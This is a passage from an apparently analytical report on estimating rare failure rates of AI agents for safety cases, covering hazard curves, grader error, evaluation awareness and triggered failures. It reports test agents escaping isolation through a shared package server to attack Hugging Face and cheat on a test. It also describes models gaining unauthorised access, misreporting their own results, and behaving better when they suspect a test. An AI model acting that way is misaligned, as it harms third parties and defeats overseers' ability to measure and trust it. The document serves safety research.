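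1 − (1 − q)^L ≈ Lq.

If each action has a 1 in a million chance of being harmful, about one in 2,000 runs of 500 actions will go wrong. A company that did 10 million such runs a year would have about 5,000 failures. Dependence between the actions cannot raise a run's probability of failure above Lq, the number of actions times the probability that each is harmful, but it can lower it. If harmful actions came in bursts of ten, only about one run in 20,000 would contain any, although those runs might do more damage.

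A bigger uncertainty is whether q stays the same as runs get longer. Statisticians call the risk of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard. They often describe a changing hazard with the Weibull curve,

P(no failure by time t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls during the run when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. When failures are rare, a run ten times as long fails about 10^k times as often. The coding agent failed in 60 of a million runs that averaged 50 actions each. If customers began giving it tasks of 500 actions, the forecast would depend heavily on k.

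| k | Hazard during the run | Failures per million runs of 500 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls | 240 |
| 1 | Constant | 600 |
| 1.5 | Rises | 1,900 |

### Whether agents have a half-life

The best-known data on this question come from METR, which tests AI agents. It records how long people take to do a set of tasks and plots agents' success rates against those times. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant hazard per minute of human working time explains the results. Each agent would then have a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and 0.1% of ten-hour tasks. It would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

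Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the same one-hour agent would complete 6% of ten-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about three seconds. Another curve, which fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, makes the tasks at 99% reliability about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right at a 1% failure rate, and the coding agent's failure rate is more than a hundred times lower than that.

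*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task, because METR's long tasks are different tasks from its short ones. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 1 per hour and half have 0.01 per hour. The success rate falls by 32% over the first hour of task length, 18% over the second and 9% over the third. The hazard seems to decline, although it is constant within every task. Reliability growth slows in the same way when some faults cause failures more often than others.

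Ruiqi Zhao reanalysed METR's data using repeated runs of each task, which provide more information, and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. For several of the strongest models, the hazard seemed to rise. This reading assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested that assumption by giving an open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The effect was larger in a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Longer coding tasks probably also come with more files and longer instructions, so tests on short tasks may understate the risk of failure even in the first few minutes of a long one.

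Other studies suggest a rising hazard, but their evidence is weaker than it first appears. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on artificial tasks. The share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. But agents rarely recovered from an error, so this share would fall even if the risk of a first error stayed constant. The type of work also matters. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, scored ten open models on how much of each task they completed. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

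All these studies measure whether the agent did the work correctly, not whether it did harm. An agent that gives up on a long task fails METR's test without harming anyone, while one that finishes by breaking a rule may pass. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied long tasks that agents could not complete without breaking a documented rule. Making the agents more persistent raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. A user who questioned the basis for each action brought the rate back to roughly its original level.

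Agents may also become less likely to follow some rules as a run goes on. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that three of four models obeyed prohibitions less as the conversation grew but continued to perform required actions. By the 13th turn of one session, Mistral Large 3 was breaking a ban on bullet points in 63% of its replies but still including a required reference number in all of them. Bullet points are harmless, and a model might obey a ban on deleting files for much longer. The company could look for this effect by recording how far into its run each of the 60 unauthorised actions occurred.

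### Tests that repeat the same tasks

A test provides less evidence than its size suggests if many of its runs are alike. Suppose the company's million runs were 1,000 variants of each of 1,000 tasks. The correlation ρ measures how much the variants of a task share an outcome. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any two runs, and 1 if they all end the same way. With n runs in total and m per task, the usual correction is

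effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the million runs equivalent to only about 91,000 independent runs. With no failures observed, the upper bound on irreversible losses then rises from 3 to about 33 per million runs, or 330 a year.

This correction is only approximate for rare events, because it is based on the variance of an average and not on the chance of seeing no losses. A simple case shows why it is roughly right. Suppose most tasks are safe, but a few dangerous ones end in a loss 1% of the time, which makes ρ about 0.01. A thousand variants of a dangerous task would almost certainly produce a loss, so a test with no losses implies that none of the 1,000 tasks was dangerous. The 95% upper bound on the share of all tasks that are dangerous is then 3 in 1,000, and 1% of that is 30 losses per million runs. If the tasks' loss rates instead followed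 a beta distribution, a standard smooth curve for varying probabilities, the same ρ would give a bound of about 13 per million. If dangerous tasks always ended in a loss, ρ would be 1 and the bound would be about 3,000 per million.

The company can't estimate ρ for irreversible losses because it has seen none, but it can estimate ρ for unauthorised actions. If its 1,000 runs of data administration were all variants of one task, that task would account for 41 of the 60 failures, and ρ would be about 0.027. If irreversible losses clustered as strongly, the bound on their rate would be about 85 per million.

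Real tests show much stronger clustering. Ruiqi Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of cases in which METR ran the same model on the same task several times. All the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) made 267 usable calls to three models but asked about only nine chemical substances. They put the effective sample size between 9 and 267.

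Testing more tasks helps much more than repeating the same ones. With ρ at 0.01, a million runs divided among 10,000 tasks would provide as much information as about 500,000 independent runs, and the bound would be 6 per million.

### What consistency scores measure

Customers usually want an agent to do the same thing each time, even though this makes repeated runs less informative. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures such consistency. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, its outcome consistency is

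(2p − 1)²,

averaged over all tasks. A task that succeeds in all five of its runs, or in none, scores 1. One that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Other scores compare the kinds of action in each run, their order, and the time and money the agent used.

The researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran each model five times on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They also tested the models with reworded instructions and faulty tools. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Models often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Recent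 models broke far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained common. The researchers left rule-breaking out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

In *New Paper*, a post about an early version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable errors stop being a problem. They doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach that level, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last. At 10 million runs a year, accuracy in that range would still mean 100 to 10,000 failures a year.

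The benchmarks are too small to check this threshold. With 95% confidence, a perfect score on 26 independent tasks shows only that accuracy is at least 89%, and a perfect score on 165 raises that to about 98%. Outcome consistency is no better at measuring rare failures. An agent with a 60-in-a-million chance of failing each task would score 0.9998, almost the same as one that never failed.

The finding of slow progress held after one update. The early version covered 14 models and contained an error in the consistency calculation, which the researchers corrected. The later version added newer models and reached much the same conclusion, although the models' stated confidence had become noticeably more accurate. It does not include more recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, so progress may have sped up since.

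### Failures with a common cause

Copies of a model share its faults, and often share instructions, tools and servers. One change can therefore make many of them fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

The average failure rate does not show this risk. Suppose the coding agent's 600 expected failures a year are independent. The company would see one or two on a typical day, and ten or more in a day only about once in 300 years. Now suppose only 300 a year are independent, but once in ten years a faulty update to a shared tool causes 3,000 failures in a day. The average is still 600 a year. In nine years out of ten, the agent would seem twice as safe as its average rate implies. In the tenth, the company might have to deal with thousands of angry customers at once.

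Running more copies in parallel provides little evidence about days when a dangerous condition affects every copy. Nine weeks of testing on 10,000 copies could bound the rate of independent losses at 1 in 10 million, but it samples only 63 days. Even if none of those days is bad, the upper bound is about 17 bad days a year. The company would learn more by creating such conditions deliberately, for example by giving every copy the same faulty update in a test environment.

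### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case in which many agents failed together. In July 2026, OpenAI was giving its models a difficult cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they turned a shared software package server into a message board, used it to reach the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many were looking for ways to cheat on the test.

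In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The tests had launched tens of thousands of agents in total. OpenAI's account does not include the number of agents that took part.

The agents had several causes of failure in common. Most of the activity came from copies of one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and they all had access to the same server. Many also faced tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

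The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" on the board. Others refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it, compared with only about 1% to 7% of all the agents launched. Part of this gap may reflect selection, since agents already trying to cheat were more likely to find the board. Even so, a test of truly isolated agents could easily have missed the danger.

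In a simple model, each failure leads to an average of r further failures among the other copies. If r is below 1, one initial failure produces an average total of 1/(1 − r) failures, including itself, which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, only the number of copies limits the average total. Testing agents separately measures how often initial failures occur, but not r.

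It is hard to estimate how often such an incident will recur, because the 700 agents count as 700 failures in a rate per run but as only one mass failure. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI consider it a one-off, partly because the test was unusual and involved an unreleased model. However, agents had also built a message board in May, and they built another in July after OpenAI had removed the first. These two events are not independent, because OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board existed. The incident also doesn't give a failure rate for OpenAI's products, because in a later test, the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

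### Using several agents to catch failures

Companies sometimes take a majority vote among several agents. Like voting among separately written programs, this relies on the agents failing independently. If three copies of the coding agent failed independently, each 60 times in a million runs, two or more would fail together about once in 93 million runs. The company would expect one such failure about every nine years. But if 10% of each copy's failures had a cause that affected all three, the vote would fail 6 times in a million runs, or 60 times a year.

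Tunctürk and colleagues studied voting with three different models. Each model read a web page about a chemical and listed its official hazard statements, and a program kept the statements that a majority had reported. If v is the probability that the voting program itself fails, and Φ is the probability that at least two models fail, then

probability of system failure = v + (1 − v)Φ.

The system's failure rate can't fall below v, however good the models are. The researchers used HIP-LLM to estimate each model's failure probability as a range. They assumed that 80% of the chemicals had more than one hazard statement.

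| System | Estimated probability of failure |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 34% to 38% |
| Majority vote, v = 0.1% | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, v = 5% | 8.3% to 10.8% |

Voting protected the system from its weakest model but was not clearly better than using the best model alone. When the researchers applied the same method to the votes, the range was 1.2% to 5.0%, somewhat better than the calculation from the separate models. The one wrong vote in 90 happened when Gemini was unavailable and one of the other two models left out a hazard, a situation the formula did not cover.

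Uncertainty about the mix of work made less difference than uncertainty about the models. Letting the share of chemicals with a single hazard statement vary from 5% to 35%, instead of fixing it at 20%, widened the range for the vote from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Tunctürk and colleagues had only nine chemicals, so they present these results as a demonstration of the method.

Shared causes also had little effect in this study. Even when the researchers assumed that every failure of the best model affected all three, the upper estimate for the vote rose only from about 6% to 7%. But the best model almost never failed, so this assumption added few shared failures. Three copies of one model could have far more failures in common.

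The company could measure this overlap before relying on a second copy of its agent as a reviewer. If the reviewer approved 6 of the 60 unauthorised actions from the test, its estimated miss rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 21%. That estimate would apply only to the kinds of failure that appeared in the test.

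## Graders that err and agents that recognise tests

A reviewer that misses some unauthorised actions in use would also have missed some in the test. The company's count of 60, and every forecast based on it, therefore depends on how accurate its grader was. Even if the grader makes no mistakes, the count may not reflect how the agent behaves in real work, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

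### Correcting the count

A grader can fail to flag a real failure, or it can flag a clean run. Its detection rate is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean runs that it flags. Together they determine how many runs it flags overall:

flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

Solving for the true rate gives

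true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

Suppose the company's grader was a language model that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1 clean run in 10,000. That produces about 100 false flags per million runs. If the 60 confirmed failures are the ones it caught, it flagged about 160 runs, and the formula gives (160 − 100) / 0.8, or 75 failures per million. The grader missed 15, and the company should expect about 750 unauthorised actions next year instead of 600.

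The false flags outnumber the real ones, so a small error in the false-positive rate badly distorts the estimated failure rate. The company would estimate 38 failures per million runs if it thought the false-positive rate was 1.3 in 10,000, but 113 if it thought the rate was 0.7 in 10,000. Measuring the false-positive rate to within about 10% takes around 100 false flags, so people would have to check a million runs. It is far less work for them to read the 160 flagged runs and discard the false alarms. The true failure rate is then the rate of confirmed failures divided by the detection rate.

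If the grader detects a loss with probability D, a test of n runs shows no losses with probability (1 − pD)^n, so the zero-failure bound must also be divided by D, giving 3/(nD). With D at 80%, the bound rises from 3 to 3.75 losses per million runs, or from 30 to about 38 losses a year.

The detection rate is hard to measure because the 15 missed failures are scattered among nearly a million unflagged runs. If people read 10,000 of those runs at random, they have only a 14% chance of finding at least one missed failure. Finding none would still be consistent with 300 missed failures per million.

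The company could instead plant 100 known failures among the runs. If the grader caught 80, the 95% interval for its detection rate would be about 71% to 87%, and the 60 confirmed failures would imply a true count of 69 to 85. The company could also use a second grader. If that grader found 50 real failures, 40 of which the first had caught, this would suggest that the first catches 80% of all failures, which again gives a total of 75. But this works only if the two graders miss different failures. If neither could recognise another 25 failures, the estimate would still be 75 but the true total would be 100.

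### Failures that graders overlook

Those 25 would probably be of unfamiliar kinds. Developers write a grader's instructions from the failures they already know about, and they usually check its accuracy on the same failures. An unfamiliar failure may also look like good work. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found cheating in all its capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a task can appear to have completed it, so a grader that checks only the result will record a success.

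Even a grader that is equally likely to catch any failure will miss rare kinds more often than common ones. If it catches each failure half the time, it has a 98% chance of noticing a kind that occurs six times in the test but only a 50% chance of noticing one that occurs once.

Half of the company's 60 failures were of kinds that reviewers saw only once. If the grader catches 95% of failures of the recurring kinds and 50% of the rest, the true count is about 30/0.95 + 30/0.5, or 92 per million. If the company had planted only familiar failures to test the grader, it would have measured a detection rate of 95% and reported 63 per million.

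Grader errors distort the estimate of the missing mass most. The Good–Turing estimate of 30 per million covers only failures that the grader would have flagged. If the grader flags half of the failures of rare kinds, the probability of a failure of a kind that nobody has recorded is 60 per million. A kind that the grader never flags contributes nothing to the estimate, however common it is.

This also weakens the main advantage of failure-free testing, which is that it covers modes nobody has imagined. The bound of 3.75 in a million assumes that the grader would notice at least 80% of losses of every kind. If it might notice only 10% of losses of some kind, the bound rises to 30 in a million. If it might miss some kind entirely, such as a leaked password that leaves no trace in the record of the run, the test gives no bound on the total.

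### What happened when people checked the records

A count of failures can be too low because some runs were never checked. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search for those transcripts had missed a set in which the model also had internet access, and that this set contained a fourth incident.

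Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

That is reassuring about incidents like these four, which all happened in tests from one outside partner. But a search that finds four out of four known incidents could still have a detection rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. The detection rates of the two stages also multiply, so if each stage caught 90% of incidents, the whole search would catch 81%. Four in 481 million is not the failure rate of agents with internet access, because most of the transcripts came from runs without it.

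People who check a grader's flags can be wrong too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer an easy way to cheat. The grader marked some runs as cheating, but the model's explanations looked so honest that peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. If the company's reviewers wrongly dismissed one real failure in ten because the agent explained it well, the 60 confirmed failures would imply about 83 in total instead of 75.

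A detection rate can also go out of date. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. A grader that caught 80% of the failures of last year's agent may catch a smaller share of this year's, so the company should plant new failures whenever it changes the model.

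### How often models suspect a test

Better grading can't help if the agent behaves unusually well because it has noticed the test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Other developers' models do this too. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

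A model can consider that it might be in a test and then decide that it isn't, or that it makes no difference. The 96% also has to be compared with how often the same model suspects a test in real work. If that rate were also 96%, the model's behaviour in tests could still be representative.

Anthropic uses a stricter measure. Another model examines Mythos 5.2's internal activity and scores whether it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts in Anthropic's behavioural audit reached the threshold on this measure, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic tells its models to behave the same whether or not they think someone is testing them, but cheema criticises the company for giving almost no estimate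 of how much Mythos 5.2's behaviour changes, or in which direction.

Reading a model's written reasoning would not be enough to tell whether it had recognised a test. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, an earlier model, did not always write down that it was aware of a test. Models can also do a good deal of other thinking without writing it down. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without any written working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

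According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, which the company says makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also found that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The fall could come from better training, better recognition of tests, or both. Anthropic and AISI disagree about a similar question, why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a repeat of one of AISI's tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

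### How suspicion changes behaviour

The direct way to find out is to change only what the model believes. On one task in the cheating benchmark, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

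These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. The line had also seemed the most revealing in earlier tests, so the average effect of such hints is probably smaller. However, the results agree with another finding, that Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the benchmark's purpose-built environments but did cheat on an ordinary coding task that happened to have exploitable flaws.

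The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes experiments in which researchers also edited models' reasoning directly. Removing a model's written thoughts about being tested made covert misbehaviour more common, and inserting such thoughts made it less common. The effect was clear but partial, perhaps because the model still believed it was being tested after those thoughts were removed from the text.

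Suppose the coding agent recognises 96% of its test runs, mistakes 5% of its real runs for tests, and fails five times as often when it doesn't suspect a test, which is roughly the ratio peralice found. If its failure rate in testing is 60 per million, the rate is about 52 per million when it suspects a test and 259 per million when it doesn't. Its overall rate in real use would then be about 248 per million, or 2,500 unauthorised actions a year.

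The effect on the zero-failure bound is larger. Only the 40,000 runs in which the agent suspected nothing are evidence of how it behaves in that state, and 40,000 clean runs give a bound of 75 per million. The agent would suspect nothing in 95% of real runs, so the bound on irreversible losses in use would be about 71 per million (710 a year) instead of 30 per million.

This matters for any test that finds no failures but that a model could recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models working as coding assistants. Two of the models often refused to engage with such research, and a refusal is little evidence of what a model would do if it accepted. AISI warned that models in later sabotage tests may have known they were being evaluated, and that those tests covered a limited number of scenarios.

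The bias can also run the other way, because a model may take more risks if it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access, and that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the challenge that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for this.

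Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such runs as important evidence rather than discard them on the grounds that the model meant no harm. They found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so its stated belief may have been an excuse. If the company threw out 20 of its 60 failures because the agent had written that the files were probably fake, it would report 40 per million rather than 60, based on the agent's own account.

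### Random and triggered failures

A random failure can occur on any run of a given kind, as when an agent occasionally mistypes a path. A triggered failure occurs only when a particular condition holds. For example, an agent might behave well until it sees a certain date and then fail often. Triggers can also arise without anyone planting them, as when a security certificate expires or a tool starts writing dates in a new format that the agent misreads.

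More testing lowers the bound on random failures, but it gives no information about failures triggered by a condition that never occurs in the test. Let r₀ be the failure rate without the condition and r₁ the rate with it. If the condition never occurs, n runs are all clean with probability (1 − r₀)^n. This does not depend on r₁, so the test is equally likely to be clean whether r₁ is zero or one. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent has a date trigger should still think so after a million clean runs in which the trigger was absent.

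Suppose the trigger date is 1 March, and from then on the agent fails in one run out of 100. A test in January would show none of these failures. At 27,400 runs a day, the company would have about 274 failures on 1 March alone.

A trigger that appears in ordinary work is less of a problem. If some customers' files contain a triggering phrase and the company draws its test runs at random from real work, the zero-failure bound covers the failures that phrase causes, as it does any other rare failure mode. The bound does not cover triggers that cannot occur in a test, such as a future date. If an agent could recognise tests perfectly, not being tested would be another such trigger.

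The company can test the agent under conditions it thinks of. If it set the clock forward to March and ran the agent 1,000 times, it would expect about ten failures, provided the agent treated the date as real. Testing 1,000 different conditions with 1,000 runs each would take a million runs. Testing every pair of them would take about 500 million, and the trigger might still be a condition the company hasn't thought of.

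Many triggers can be easier to forecast than a single date, which comes without warning. If 120 separate triggers were each due to come up at a random time in the next ten years, the company would meet about one a month, and after a year it would have a fair idea of the rate.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a related distinction between pervasive misalignment and misalignment that depends on context. It claims that unknown severe misalignment of the pervasive kind is very unlikely in the models it covers. For the context-dependent kind, it claims that the expected harm is low and that catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated, but acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The difference makes sense because ordinary testing gives much better evidence about behaviour that occurs in most contexts than about behaviour that appears only in particular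 ones.

### How far realistic replay and model internals help

The best way to deal with agents that recognise tests is to make the tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to give test environments realistic tool responses and data, since inconsistencies can reveal the test. GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

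If the company's agent recognised 10% of replayed runs as tests instead of 96%, and still mistook 5% of real runs for tests, a fivefold difference in behaviour would bias the measured failure rate by only about 4%. The bound on irreversible losses would fall from 71 to about 3.2 per million. So realistic replay could remove nearly all of this error for work that resembles past work. This is less certain for the newest models, because they recognise tests more readily than GPT-5.2 and because agents' long tasks are harder to imitate than chats. *where we are on evaluation awareness* argues that adequate methods for handling the problem are not yet in place.

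Replay helps much less with triggers, because recorded work contains only past conditions. Even a more faithful copy of last month's conversations contains last month's dates, so it would not reveal a failure triggered by a later date.

Measurements of a model's internal activity can help a tester identify runs in which the model treated the situation as a test without mentioning it, and estimate the failure rate separately for the rest. The estimate depends on how accurate the measurements are. If the company's measurements missed half of the runs in which the agent suspected a test, 48% of all runs would be wrongly counted as unsuspecting, far outnumbering the 4% that really were. The failure rate among runs that looked unsuspecting would then be about 68 per million, while the true rate for unsuspecting runs was 259 per million.

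ARC proposes estimating the probability of failure from a model's internal calculations, which could in principle account for a trigger that no sample contains. But researchers have so far tested such estimates only on small networks, and each estimate depends on an assumed distribution of inputs. If that distribution gives no probability to dates after February, the estimate will leave out any failures in March.

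## What a failure rate can support in a safety case

A company that relies on a failure rate has to defend both the number and the assumptions behind it. Engineers do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulation requires safety cases, and some AI developers now publish similar arguments about their models.

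### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a common notation for safety cases. An argument connects a top claim to narrower claims, which the writer keeps dividing until evidence can support each one directly. If a step depends on an assumption, the writer states the assumption as a separate claim and defends it. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then look for the step that seems wrong.

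The top claim for the coding agent might be that it is acceptably safe for next year's work. That is too vague to test, so the company would replace it with a list of requirements, including that the expected number of irreversible losses be no more than one in 10 million runs. It would then need to argue that the list is complete and that each limit is strict enough. The safety case would therefore contain two failure rates, a target near the top and a measured rate near the bottom.

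To find the requirements, Dong and colleagues use a method from the chemical industry called a hazard and operability study. A team of experts takes each thing the system should do and asks what would happen if it did too much, too little or nothing. For example, a system that clears temporary files could cause data loss by deleting too much, or let the disk fill up by deleting nothing. The team then links causes to consequences in a fault tree, which has the unwanted outcome at the top and component failures at the bottom. If any one of several rare events can cause the outcome, their probabilities roughly add. If all of them must happen together, their probabilities multiply, provided the events are independent. Engineers can use the tree to calculate the probability of the outcome, or start from a limit on that probability and work out how often each component may fail.

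The limit has to come from somewhere else. British law in many industries requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, taking account of the cost of reducing them further. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Dong and colleagues found no agreed practice for certifying systems with learned components, and thought comparison with human performance was the most promising basis for many of them. If the company's engineers destroyed irreplaceable data once in 2 million tasks, an equally safe agent would cause five losses a year, so a target of one would be five times stricter. To make this comparison, the company would need to know how many tasks its engineers had done and how many such losses they had caused.

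### Arguing from a component's error rate

For a learned classifier, such as one that recognises traffic lights, Dong and colleagues measure the probability that it gets a random input wrong, where inputs are drawn from the operational profile (the distribution of inputs in use). They estimate the profile from data, estimate how often the classifier is wrong in a small region around each data point, and weight each region's error rate by how likely its inputs are in use. The safety case has to argue that the assessor did each step rigorously. It also has to separate dangerous errors, such as labelling a red light green, from errors that only reduce performance.

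The method gets its correct answers with little effort. In the image datasets that earlier researchers studied, pictures of different things differed so much that a small change to one could not turn it into a picture of another. A tester can therefore generate many slightly altered versions of a picture and assume that they all have the same correct label as the original. This doesn't work for a coding agent's instructions, because adding the word "don't" to "delete the old backups" reverses the correct action. The structure of the argument carries over to agents much better than the method of estimating the error rate.

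### The argument for the coding agent

The company's target is 1 loss in 10 million runs, which would take about 30 million clean runs to establish. Its million clean runs support only 3 in a million, so the argument has to make up a factor of 30 from something other than the test. It might go as follows:

1. A million test runs ended without a recorded irreversible loss.
2. Reviewers would have noticed any loss.
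3. The runs were independent of one another.
4. Next year's work will have the same mix as the test.
5. The agent will behave in use as it did in the test.
6. The agent and its tools will stay the same all year.
7. Therefore, at 95% confidence, the agent causes at most 3 losses per million runs.
8. Safeguards that were absent from the test will stop at least 29 out of 30 of those losses.
9. Therefore, at most 1 run in 10 million will end in a loss.

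Only the first premise is a simple observation, and the others can be false. If data administration grew to 1% of the work, the bound would rise from 3 per million to 30. If the agent recognised nearly all its tests, as in the earlier example, the bound would be about 71 per million. If a new model replaced the current one in April, most of the year's runs would come from an agent that the company had not tested.

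Testing premise 8 takes far fewer trials than testing the agent's overall loss rate. If the safeguards stop all of 89 realistic attempts to destroy data, the company can say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 30. But the bounds on the agent and the safeguards could each be wrong 5% of the time, so together they guarantee only 90% confidence. To have 95% confidence in the conclusion, the company could set each bound at 97.5% confidence, which would take about 135 attempts.

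Those attempts are hard to choose because they should resemble the losses that the agent would cause, and the company has never seen one. If it tests 135 file deletions, it learns nothing about leaked passwords. The result for the safeguards therefore covers only the kinds of loss in the trial, while the bound on the agent covers every kind that reviewers would notice.

Doubt about the premises can also outweigh the calculated rate. Suppose the company is 99% sure that all its premises are true, but thinks the loss rate could be 1 in 10,000 if one of them is false. That 1% of doubt adds 1 in a million to the expected loss rate, or ten losses a year, which is ten times the target. If the doubt is about whether the agent behaves differently in tests, another million clean test runs won't reduce it.

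The estimation methods could contribute to the argument in different ways:

| Method | What it adds about irreversible losses |
|---|---|
| Failure-free testing | An upper bound of 30 a year |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | Confidence in the target, nearly all of it from the prior belief |
| Replay of real work | Evidence that the test resembles real use |
| Missing mass | A warning that about half of unauthorised actions will be of new kinds |
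| Reliability growth models | A forecast of unauthorised actions, for planning |
| Importance sampling | An estimate for known routes to a loss, which leaves out unknown ones |
| Staged estimation | The same, or an upper bound if every route must pass a barrier that the company can test |
| Extreme value theory | A warning that some untested tasks are probably riskier than any in the test |

None of these gets the company to its target from a million runs. It could instead claim at most one expected loss before the next review, which is much weaker than at most one a year. A bound of 3 per million supports that claim for the next 333,000 runs, or about 12 days of the planned work. If those runs were also clean, the company would have 1.33 million clean runs, enough to support the same claim for another 444,000. The new runs would come from real customers, which would help with the doubts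 about the mix of work and about tests.

### Multiplying situation, failure and safeguards

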